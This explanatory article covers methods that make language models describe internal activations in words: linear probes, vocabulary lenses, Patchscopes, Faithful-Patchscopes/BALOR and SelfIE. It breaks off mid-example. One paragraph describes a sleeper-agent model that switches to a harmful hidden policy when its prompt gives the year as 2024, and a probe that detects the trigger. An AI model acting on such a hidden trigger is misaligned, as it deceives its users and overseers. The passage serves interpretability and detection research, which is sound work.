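# Methods that describe a language model's internal activations in natural language: SelfIE, LatentQA and their successors

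## What an activation is, and what a linear probe can read from it

Activation verbalization is a family of methods in which a language model describes, in ordinary sentences, the internal state of a language model, often a copy of itself. It is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The internal state is a long vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers take an activation from the target model, feed it to a model called the verbalizer, and read the text it produces. The central cases are SelfIE, in which a model describes its own activations without further training, and LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. Both go beyond the linear probe, an older and much simpler tool, and most of the doubts about verbalizers were first raised about probes.

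### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may be split into several tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. A forward pass is one complete computation from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token.

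Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at "it" can encode which noun "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small nonlinear network that works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to its input vector. If the layer receives h, attention produces h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP then produces h′ + MLP(h′).

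Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. They compare it to a communication channel because every layer reads from it and writes to it, while the stream itself does no processing. What one layer writes stays there unless another layer deletes it. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

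An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one token position. A 20-token sentence in a 32-layer model therefore has 640 activations, counting one after each layer. Papers also call them hidden states, hidden representations or hidden embeddings. In the early layers, an activation holds little more than the identity of its token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

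Any meaning in an activation lies in directions through the activation space, that is, in particular weighted combinations of many entries. A single entry has no meaning of its own because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before.

### Changing a model's weights, and moving its activations

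Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples, to adapt it to a new task. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so a common alternative is to train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The original weight matrix W stays frozen while training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent of the 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which is convenient when the same model has to serve as both target and verbalizer.

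Patching changes a model's activations during a run without changing its weights. A researcher runs a model on one prompt, saves the activation at some layer and position, then starts a run on another prompt and replaces an activation in that run with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual. Patching began as a causal test, in which researchers move an activation from a run on an input with a certain property into a run on an input without it. If the output shifts towards the property, the activation carried information about it that the model uses. Verbalizers use the same operation to get a description of an activation. They insert the activation at a placeholder token in a prompt that asks for a description, a step usually called injection, and the text the model then generates is the reading.

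### The linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that takes an activation as its input. For a yes-or-no property it computes

score = w·h + b

which multiplies each entry of the activation h by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A score above zero counts as yes. To train one, a researcher collects texts, labels each for the property, runs the target model on them, saves the activations at a chosen layer and position, and adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels. Held-out texts then show whether the probe has found anything general. For several classes there is one weight vector per class, and a softmax over the scores.

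In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the success of linear probes across many models and concepts as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and projecting an activation onto that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. They also list counterexamples, such as features that interact nonlinearly, so they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

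In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and switches to a harmful hidden policy when the year is 2024. They averaged the activations on prompts where the assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, did the same for "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction w. None of these prompts contained the trigger, yet the resulting score separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99 percent (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one). MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of input are so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. If so, the probe's success does not show that its direction represents danger.

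Training a linear probe requires labelled examples and classes chosen in advance. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) notes that this scales badly when there are many classes and fails when nobody knows the categories beforehand. The probe's output is also just a number. A probe for deception might return 0.93, for example, but that doesn't identify who is deceiving whom, or about what.

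There is also a gap between information that a probe can find and information that the model uses. An activation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer ever reads. Amnesic probing tests for this by deleting the probe's direction from the activation:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The forward pass then continues with h̃ in place of h. If the model gets worse at a task, the deleted information mattered for that task. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes for generating hypotheses and detection, and ask for causal tests before anyone claims that a model relies on what a probe finds.

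### Vocabulary lenses

A vocabulary lens gets rid of the labels. The model already has a device for turning its last activation into words, the unembedding matrix, and a lens applies that device early:

softmax(W_U f(h))

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the reader looks at the most probable ones. The logit lens and the tuned lens differ in their choice of f. In the logit lens, f is the identity, so the activation goes into W_U unchanged, as if the model had stopped computing at that layer. This works tolerably in late layers and poorly in early ones, where the activation is not yet in the format that W_U decodes. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned affine map, f(h) = Ah + c, with a separate matrix A and constant c for each layer, fitted to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. It predicts the model's output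 better than the logit lens does, but because every layer is fitted to the final prediction, the readout may not show an intermediate step that differs from it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) recently extended this approach with the Jacobian lens, which computes the map from the model's own derivatives. For each layer, the method calculates how a small change in the activation shifts the final-layer vectors at the same and all later positions, then averages the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J h)), where norm is the model's final rescaling step. The top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not necessarily next. When a prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readout included "halfway" and "done",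 which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the top tokens are mostly noise.

All of these lenses are limited to outputting single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should represent the concept of a black hole as an intermediate step towards "event horizon". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens lists "black" in eighth place, and the reader has to guess whether it stands for "black hole" or another phrase, such as "black coffee".

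### What changes with a verbalizer

With a verbalizer, a researcher can ask a new question about an activation in words, without training a new classifier. For example, the same decoder can be given the same activation with "What is the speaker's attitude to the topic?" or "Which country is this about?" The answer is open text, so it can include something the researcher had not thought to list. The decoder is also a deep nonlinear network, a whole language model or most of one, whereas a linear probe computes a single weighted sum.

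The difference in computing power is easy to show on a small example. Take sentences of the form "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain". Let p be +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not". Let q be +1 if the city really is in the country named and −1 otherwise. The sentence is true exactly when the product pq is +1:

| Sentence | p | q | pq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
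| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose that the activation holds p along one direction and q along another, and nothing else relevant. Any linear probe then computes αp + βq + c for some numbers α, β and c. To get both true sentences right, it needs α + β + c > 0 and −α − β + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. To get both false sentences right, it needs −α + β + c < 0 and α − β + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0. Since c cannot be both positive and negative, the probe gets at least one sentence wrong. It can get the other three right. For example, the score p + q − 1 fails only on "Paris is not in Spain".

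A network with two hidden units gets all four cases right. One unit outputs p + q when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −p − q. Their sum is 2 when p and q agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives the product. This is an old puzzle in neural network research. Barez and colleagues trace the study of what a given architecture can and cannot represent back to Minsky and Papert in 1969.

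If the target model had itself computed the product, which gives the truth of the sentence, and stored the result along a third direction, a linear probe would have found it there. The probe's failure therefore suggests that the sentence's truth is not linearly represented at that layer. The small network succeeds whether or not the model has stored this result, so its success shows that the truth of the sentence can be computed from the activation but leaves open whether the target model ever computed it.

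### A decoder that supplies its own knowledge

Unlike a small probe, a verbalizer (a language model that describes activations) can draw on everything it learned in training. Suppose an activation encodes "Paris" and nothing more. A verbalizer that receives it can still answer "the capital of France", because the link between Paris and France is in the verbalizer's own weights. That answer is true of Paris but may be false as a description of the target model's state at that moment, since the target model may have been processing Paris as the home of a football club, or just as a string to copy.

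Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that, in patching generally, the computation after the patch can add information, so a correct answer does not prove that the patched activation stored everything the answer contains. Patching does guarantee that the decoder receives nothing else from the original prompt, because the activation is processed outside that prompt. Gong and colleagues cite a finding that the decoder's familiar word associations may also override what an injected activation carries, making the output plausible but wrong.

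Researchers who work with probes had this argument years earlier, over decoders that now look tiny. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. Their test was to give the probe a task on which the representation should be of no help. They took part-of-speech tagging, with its 45 tags, and assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps in every sentence. Nothing about language predicts such tags, so a probe can only memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. These are their figures for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

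| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on real tags. The large MLP does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorizes a good deal. Researchers still use this method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks its probes against controls trained on altered labels. In one case the labels are random but tied to a state's position in the reasoning chain, because position alone predicts part of the outcome.

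*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) took the opposing view a year after Hewitt and Liang. It defines the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the property T. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty H(T|R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this definition, one should always use the strongest probe available, and there is no longer a distinction between reading a representation and learning the task.

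Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, a model's activations hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself, because the activations are a deterministic function of the sentence. Under the mild assumption that no two inputs produce identical vectors, they hold exactly as much. The amount of information therefore gives no reason to look inside the model. But a trained network does change how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues say that the field needs a formal definition of that ease.

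Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one candidate. They score a probe by the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, so a probe that relies on great complexity for its accuracy needs a longer message. This seems the better way to put the question, because it keeps what is right in Hewitt and Liang's worry without banning strong decoders. It also accounts for the product example, where the truth of the sentence can be recovered with a somewhat more complex probe.

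None of these remedies carries over easily to a decoder that is itself a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, which scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Control tasks would rank it as the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper ranked it as the most selective. The paper attributes the disagreement to the control task, which assumes that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. That assumption looks doubtful, because the labels are assigned by word, and a representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes the labels easier to memorize. Hewitt and Liang give the same explanation for why probes were less selective on ELMo's first layer than on its second.

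The problem becomes extreme when the decoder is powerful enough. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sutter and colleagues showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialized network to any causal model a researcher chooses. A verbalizer has billions of weights and can interpret text. If it can reconstruct the input text from the activations, it can answer most questions about that text without relying on anything else the target model computed.

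The theorem of Pimentel and colleagues covers only properties of the sentence. An activation also depends on the target model's weights, so it may contain information about the model that is missing from the text, such as signs of a behaviour it learned in training. Researchers test for such information by comparing a verbalizer's answers with those of a model that sees only the input text.

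## Patchscopes: reading an activation by moving it into another prompt

A vocabulary lens turns an activation into words in one step, by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. Patchscopes, the framework that Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, uses the layers of a language model instead. It inserts the activation into the model's computation on a different prompt, and the wording of that prompt determines what kind of information comes out. In its basic form, Patchscopes needs no training.

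### The procedure and its five choices

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation at "France", somewhere in the middle layers, is enough to recover the name of the French capital. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text that contains "France" (the source prompt) and save the activation at that token and a chosen layer.
2. Optionally, transform the saved activation with a function f.
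3. Start a run on another prompt, "The capital of X is", and compute it up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the activation at X with the saved one, let the remaining layers run, and read the text that the model generates.

If the text begins with "Paris", the capital can be decoded from the activation. Write h(i, ℓ) for the activation at position i and layer ℓ of the source run, and h̄ for activations in the other run. The replacement is then

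h̄(i\*, ℓ\*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

Five choices define a particular Patchscope:

- the inspection prompt T, here "The capital of X is"
- the position i\* in T that receives the activation, here the position of X
- the mapping f, which can be the identity, a learned linear or affine map, or something more complex
- the model M\* that runs T, which acts as the verbalizer
- the injection layer ℓ\*, the layer of M\* at which the activation goes in

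The paper uses "target" for everything on the receiving side, so its "target model" is the verbalizer and its "source model" is the model under study.

The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases of Patchscopes. If ℓ\* is the last layer, the only step left in the inspection run is the multiplication by W_U, and the wording of T makes no difference because no later layer can mix it in. This is the logit lens if f is the identity and the tuned lens if f is a learned affine map. Some causal tests also fit the scheme. Attention knockout, for instance, keeps the same prompt and sets f(h) to zero. The linear probe doesn't fit, and the paper's table of configurations doesn't include it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't count this classification as a result in itself. They used it to show which combinations nobody had tried, since earlier work had mostly patched activations back into the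 same model on the same prompt.

### Recovering the next token

Patchscopes can be compared most directly with the lenses on their own task, guessing the model's final next-token prediction from an earlier activation. For this task, the inspection prompt is a short list of repetitions, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which leads the model to repeat whatever stands at the question mark. Patchscopes inserts the activation at the question mark, at the same layer it came from.

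Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, using 2,000 samples from the Pile, a large public corpus of training text. They fitted the tuned lens's maps on another 10,000 samples. From layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt recovered the model's top prediction more often than either lens in all four models, with a gain of up to 98 percent in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, every method did badly, but the tuned lens did slightly better than the others.

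Some of this advantage may come from extra computation. An activation from layer 15 still passes through all the later layers of the inspection run, whereas a lens skips them. The experiment does show that those later layers can often complete the prediction without access to the source text.

### Asking for an attribute

"The capital of X is" is an example of a prompt that states a relation and leaves a gap for its subject. To compare such prompts with linear probes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a dataset of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States", "largest city of" and "New York City". They took Wikipedia passages that mention the subject, saved GPT-J's activation at the subject's last token, and injected it into a prompt like "The largest city in x". They kept only facts that GPT-J could complete by itself, and only relations with at least 15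 examples, which left 12 relations and 1,453 examples. The linear probes were logistic regressions, trained separately for each layer.

The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six of the 12 relations, without any training data. The probe was significantly better on one. Accuracy here is an average over the layers from which the activation came:

| Relation | Probe (%) | Patchscope (%) |
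|---|---|---|
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| CEO of a company | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Company that makes a product | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| General category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The scoring favours the Patchscope. An example counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in 20 generated tokens for any injection layer, so the Patchscope gets one attempt per layer and the probe gets only one in total. The probe also had little data, since half of the relations had fewer than 40 examples, and it can only name answers that occur in its training set. Its 5 percent on CEOs may be due more to this shortage than to how GPT-J represents companies.

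The verbalizer's own knowledge also contributes to these scores, as in the earlier example of Paris and "the capital of France". If the activation at "Microsoft" identifies the company, the later layers can supply the CEO. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore do not claim that the activation explicitly stores the attribute.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. The Patchscope's accuracy drops for activations from late layers. *Patchscopes* suggests that these activations may have shifted towards predicting the next token, which would make the attribute harder to reach but not necessarily remove it.

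### "Alexander the Great", layer by layer

A probe is a poor tool for following how a model works out which entity a name refers to, because someone would have to list the wrong candidates in advance. For this purpose Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote an inspection prompt with three examples of a subject and its description, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", followed by the placeholder x. They took the activation at the last token of a name from each of the first ten layers and injected it at x, at the same layer. For "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B continued like this:

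| Layer | Generated text | Entity, as the paper reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Britain: Country in the European Union" | Great Britain |
| 2 | "Wall Street Crash of 1929: Financial crisis in the United States" | the Great Depression |
| 3 | "Wall Street Bubble: The Great Depression" | the Great Depression |
| 4 | "Wall Street: Wall Street in New York City" | Wall Street |
| 5 | "Ancient Greek ruler", and more in that vein | Alexander the Great |

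The activation is at the position of "Great", and attention brings in the earlier words over several layers. By layer 5, enough information about "Alexander" has arrived for the description to be right. At layer 1, the activation holds little more than the token "Great", and the verbalizer continues it with a word that often follows, so a description of Great Britain is not evidence that Pythia represents Great Britain there. The layer at which the description becomes correct is informative about the target model, but the particular wrong entities probably come from the verbalizer.

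Ghandeharioun and colleagues also ran the test on 200 very popular and 200 obscure entities, and compared the generated descriptions with those on Wikipedia. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. For the Vicuna models, similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. It was much lower for the obscure entities.

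The fall may be a side effect of the method. Injecting an activation at layer 7 replaces the one at x from that layer on, but x's own activations remain in the layers below, where every newly generated token can attend to them. The paper calls this placeholder contamination. With "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B described the hotel company at layers 2 to 4 and a "Socialite and television personality" at layers 5 and 6. From layer 7 on, it produced texts such as "x is a placeholder".

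That error is easy to spot, but others may not be. Barez and colleagues point out that an injected activation can push the verbalizer into a state unlike any that occurred in training, which can distort the content or lose part of it. Ordinary language models aren't trained to interpret activations from another prompt, so later methods such as LatentQA train the verbalizer to do this.

### Patching into a larger model

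The verbalizer can be a different model from the one under study. Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and from Pythia 6.9B into Pythia 12B. The two models in each pair represent things differently, so f can no longer be the identity. For next-token prediction, the researchers instead fitted affine maps from the smaller model's layers to the larger model's layers. With the repetition prompt and the best combinations of layers, this method correctly recovered about 70 percent of tokens for the Vicuna pair and 80 percent for the Pythia pair. Injecting into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

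Vicuna 13B generally produced entity descriptions closer to Wikipedia's when reading Vicuna 7B's activations than Vicuna 7B did when reading its own, for both popular and obscure entities. The Pythia pair showed no comparable benefit, because the smaller Pythia already described its own activations better than the larger one did. The Vicuna result is ambiguous because the larger model has more background knowledge about the entities, which could bring its descriptions closer to Wikipedia's even if it did not read the activations any better.

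### Repairing two-step questions

Patchscopes can also serve as an intervention. A model may correctly name the company that made Visual Basic and the person who runs Microsoft, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Ghandeharioun and colleagues split such prompts in two. They took the activation at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script", which probably represents Microsoft, and wrote it into the last position of "The current CEO of". Neither part could attend to the other's tokens, so the model only had to complete the simpler prompt.

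Vicuna 13B reached 50 percent accuracy this way, compared with 19.57 percent with plain generation and 35.71 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering.

These 2024 figures come from a very small test. It used only the 46 of 1,104 questions for which Vicuna got each step right on its own, so 50 percent means 23 questions. The chain-of-thought score of 35.71 percent doesn't match any whole number of questions out of 46, so it may come from a slightly different set. For patching, a question counted as solved if any pair of source and injection layers produced the answer. With Vicuna's 40 layers, that allows up to 1,600 attempts per question. The chain-of-thought baseline got one attempt and only 20 tokens to reason and answer.

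The method also requires knowing in advance where to split the question. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present it as a proof of concept rather than a competitor to chain of thought, which seems right. Still, the successful cases show that the model can use the activation in place of the company's name in further computation, which a description of the activation could not show.

### When familiar associations override the activation

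In the attribute experiments, the correct answer was also the usual one, so a verbalizer could pass by recognising the subject and ignoring everything else the source text had added to the activation. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where the source text contradicts the usual association. (This is a different group from the one behind the black-hole example.) In the main example, the source prompt is "Here is a purple broccoli", the activation comes from "broccoli", and the inspection prompt asks whether the colour of x is green or purple. The verbalizer answers green, although the faithful answer is purple.

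To measure the effect, they collected 1,146 object names and found the two colours that occur most often with each in a public reproduction of Llama's training data. The source prompt always gave the object the less common of the two colours. They then separated out the objects for which a model without context picks the more common colour, whichever option comes first.

Across Llama2-7b, Llama3.2-1b, Llama3-8b and Qwen3-4b, faithfulness was 11.84 to 28.47 percent lower on these objects than on the rest, and 18.84 percent lower on average. The models named the colour from the source text in 23 to 48 percent of these cases, below the 50 percent expected from choosing between the two options at random.

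Frequency in the training text only partly explains the fixed preferences. A larger frequency gap between the two colours made a fixed preference more likely in all four models, but it only weakly predicted which objects would show one (AUROC 0.58 to 0.62).

Telling the verbalizer to ignore its background knowledge did not reliably help. On a set of gender associations, three different instructions of this kind reduced Qwen3-4b's rate of faithful answers from 34.78 percent to below 9. Gong and colleagues therefore correct the verbalizer's output scores directly, with a method called BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration). It runs the inspection prompt T with the injected activation, and also a contrast prompt T\* that has the ordinary word "broccoli" in the same place. The scores on T\* show what the model would answer from habit. BALOR combines the two sets of scores before the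 softmax:

corrected score = (1 + α) · score on T − α · score on T\*

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that green scores 5 and purple 2 on the contrast prompt, while green scores 4 and purple 3.5 with the injected activation, so the uncorrected answer is green. With α = 1, green gets 2 · 4 − 5 = 3 and purple gets 2 · 3.5 − 2 = 5, so the answer becomes purple. The activation had moved the scores towards purple, but not enough to overcome the model's habit of answering green. For longer answers, BALOR repeats the calculation at every token.

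On the two-option colour questions, the correction raised Llama3-8b's rate of faithful answers from 23.40 to 56.42 percent, the largest gain among the four models. This improvement suggests that the activations often encoded the unusual colour but the decoding failed to recover it.

The test cannot fully establish this because the less common attribute is always the right one. A correction that only pushed the verbalizer away from its usual answers would also score well. Distinguishing the two would require sources such as "a green broccoli", where the common attribute is correct. BALOR also needs a word to put into the contrast prompt. The choice is simple for a noun like "broccoli" but less clear for an activation at a full stop, which may summarise a whole sentence.

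## SelfIE: a model describes its own activations without training

*SelfIE* (Self-Interpretation of Embeddings; Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a chat model's ability to summarize a user's message to read activations, which the paper calls hidden embeddings. It puts an activation in place of the message and asks the model for a summary. SelfIE appeared at about the same time as Patchscopes and fits its general scheme. The inspection prompt asks the model to summarize or repeat the message, the activation is inserted unchanged, and the same model is both target and verbalizer.

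### The interpretation prompt

As in Patchscopes, the researcher saves an activation from a run on the original text and injects it into a run on a second prompt, which Chen and colleagues call the interpretation prompt. In the standard version, the user's turn contains only a placeholder token, and the model continues an assistant reply that already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

In the second run, SelfIE overwrites the placeholder's activation at a chosen layer k. It repeats this on every forward pass, once for each token of the description.

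Most of the experiments use Llama-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers. The placeholder appears five times in the prompt, and all five receive the same activation. SelfIE inserts the activation at layer k = 3, whichever layer it came from, so an activation from layer 60 passes through most of the network a second time.

One advantage of inserting so early is that it limits placeholder contamination, because the placeholder's own activations survive only in the lowest layers.

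The drawback is that layer 3 has to process a vector that it would normally never receive. SelfIE therefore depends on the layers sharing a common representation. Chen and colleagues expect a direction to mean roughly the same thing at different depths because all layers add to one residual stream.

This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the addition alone, because layers could write to the same vector in different formats. The tuned lens gives some reason for doubt, since it needs a separate map for each layer. Chen and colleagues rely on their experiments to address the question.

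### Which words come from the activation

Language models tend to keep writing, and many SelfIE descriptions continued beyond what the activation encoded. Chen and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may encode that whole statement, or it may encode only Mount Everest, and the model added the rest because such sentences often continue that way.

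To tell these cases apart, they compute a relevancy score for each token of the description:

relevancy of tᵢ = P(tᵢ | I, t₍<ᵢ₎, h) − P(tᵢ | I, t₍<ᵢ₎)

Here I is the interpretation prompt, t₍<ᵢ₎ is the sequence of tokens before tᵢ, and h is the inserted activation. The first term is the probability of tᵢ with the activation inserted, and the second is its probability with the placeholder unchanged. Both runs contain the same earlier description tokens, so the difference isolates the activation's effect on the probability of tᵢ.

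With invented probabilities, and each word counted as one token, the calculation could look like this:

| Word | With activation | Without activation | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Everest | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| popular | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| tourist | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| attraction | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

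In this case, only "Mount" and "Everest" depend on the activation. After generating those words, the model would have written about tourists even without the activation.

A word can score low even when the activation encodes the idea it expresses. If the activation encoded tourism, for example, the scores of "popular" and "tourist" should rise, but the score of "attraction" would stay near zero, because "popular tourist" already makes that word very likely in both runs.

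High scores also need careful interpretation, because they show that the activation caused the verbalizer to write a word, not that the target model represented what the word means. For example, if the verbalizer calls the purple broccoli from *Faithful-Patchscopes* green, "green" can score highly because the comparison run contains no broccoli and is unlikely to produce that word. BALOR's contrast prompt does contain "broccoli", so BALOR can subtract the verbalizer's habit of calling broccoli green, but SelfIE's score cannot.

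### Reading the state of a game world

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE quantitatively using TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games. Each sample has a context that describes rooms, objects and the player's actions. The sample also names one object from the context, such as a wooden door, and gives two states for it, one that is true at the end of the context ("closed") and one that is false ("open"). They generated 12,900 samples and used 9,500 to train linear probes and 3,400 for evaluation.

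The target model reads the context followed by the object's name, and SelfIE takes the activation at that last mention. The interpretation prompt is now meant to get the object's current state rather than a summary. It includes the start of a reply in which the assistant promises to choose strictly between the two states, listed in random order, and the reply stops just before the object's current state. An answer counts as correct if it contains the true state.

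A model could do well here by relying on the fact that doors in games are usually closed. Chen and colleagues removed such shortcuts from the data until a linear probe given only the object or only the context could do no better than chance.

The probe they compared with SelfIE is more flexible than a classifier with fixed classes. It uses the target model's own final-layer activations for the sentences "the wooden door is closed" and "the wooden door is open", called c₊ and c₋, and learns a matrix W. It predicts the first state if

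c₊ᵀ W h > c₋ᵀ W h

One matrix can therefore be used for all objects and states. Chen and colleagues trained versions on 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100 samples and on the full training set.

SelfIE used no training samples and was right in 60 to 80 percent of cases, with better results for activations from later layers. It was about as accurate as the probe trained on 100 samples.

Random guessing would be right half the time, so these percentages overstate how often the verbalizer reads the state. Suppose it reads the state in a fraction r of cases and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then r + (1 − r)/2, so an accuracy of 60 percent corresponds to r = 20 percent, and 80 percent to r = 60 percent. Chen and colleagues describe the result as recovering 60 to 80 percent of the information about the object's state, which this calculation does not support.

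Matching the 100-sample probe is also a modest result. Activations in Llama-2-70B have 8,192 entries, so W has about 67 million, and 100 examples can determine only a small part of it. (The strongest probe's training set size is unclear, because the text gives 9,500 samples but the legend of the results chart gives 174,798 for the full dataset.) The comparison does support the practical case for SelfIE, that a researcher with few or no labels can get some information from an activation straight away.

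The forced choice limits what the test shows about ordinary SelfIE descriptions. It shows that the activation often carries enough information to tip the verbalizer towards one of two answers supplied by the researcher. An open summary of the same activation might not mention the door at all, and the test doesn't estimate how many of the things it did mention would be true. A linear probe can answer the same kind of closed question, so the experiment doesn't test free description, the main feature SelfIE offers over a probe.

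### Insertion layer and model size

Chen and colleagues used the same task to check two of their settings. They varied k and found that inserting the activation below layer 20 generally gave higher accuracy than inserting it later. In their explanation, the final position, where the model writes its answer, can only receive the inserted activation through attention in the layers above k, so inserting it too late leaves too few layers for this.

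The good results at low k also give the shared-representation hypothesis some support. Activations from late layers still produced above-chance answers when inserted near the bottom of the network, so layer 3 and the layers after it can use at least some of the information in a late activation, although choosing between two answers requires only a little of it.

Smaller models did worse on the task. Much of the difference came from answers that ignored the instruction to choose one of the two states. These made up 27.17 percent of answers from the 7B model, 17.68 percent from the 13B model and 3.84 percent from the 70B model. After Chen and colleagues removed them, the three models had similar accuracy.

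This suggests that the smaller models' activations hold the information and that the smaller verbalizers are worse at following instructions. But the filtering could also inflate their scores. If a model tends to stray from the instructions when an activation is hard to read, removing those answers leaves the easier cases. In both cases, a SelfIE score depends on what the activation contains and on how well the model follows instructions, which doesn't affect a linear probe.

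### A syrup pool, a trolley and an invented doctor

Most of the interest in SelfIE came from its open descriptions. In the physics example, Llama had to say in one word whether swimming through syrup would be harder than swimming through water. It answered "Harder". Chen and colleagues then read three of the activations behind this answer:

| Layer | Position | Description, in short |
|---|---|---|
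| 20 | "through" | swimming through a glittery liquid |
| 30 | end of "syrup" | swimming through a liquid thicker than water |
| 65 | end of the user's turn | viscosity measures a fluid's resistance to flow |

SelfIE interprets this as a line of reasoning in which the model first extracts the glittery aspect of syrup, then identifies thickness as the relevant quality, and finally retrieves the concept of viscosity.

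The story rests on three activations from different positions, out of the close to 4,000 that a prompt of nearly 50 tokens produces in an 80-layer model. The middle step fits the answer well, but "glittery" is a strange thing to extract from syrup, and could be a misreading of a vector that layer 3 doesn't handle well. The mention of viscosity could also have come from the verbalizer. Even if the activation at layer 65 encoded only "thick liquid", a verbalizer that knows some physics could have produced the definition by itself.

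In the trolley example, Llama had to decide whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. It answered "Yes" when the prompt asked for one word, but when the prompt also asked for a reason, it answered "No" and explained that pulling the lever would be an active decision. That explanation can't account for the "Yes", so Chen and colleagues looked at the activations from the one-word version.

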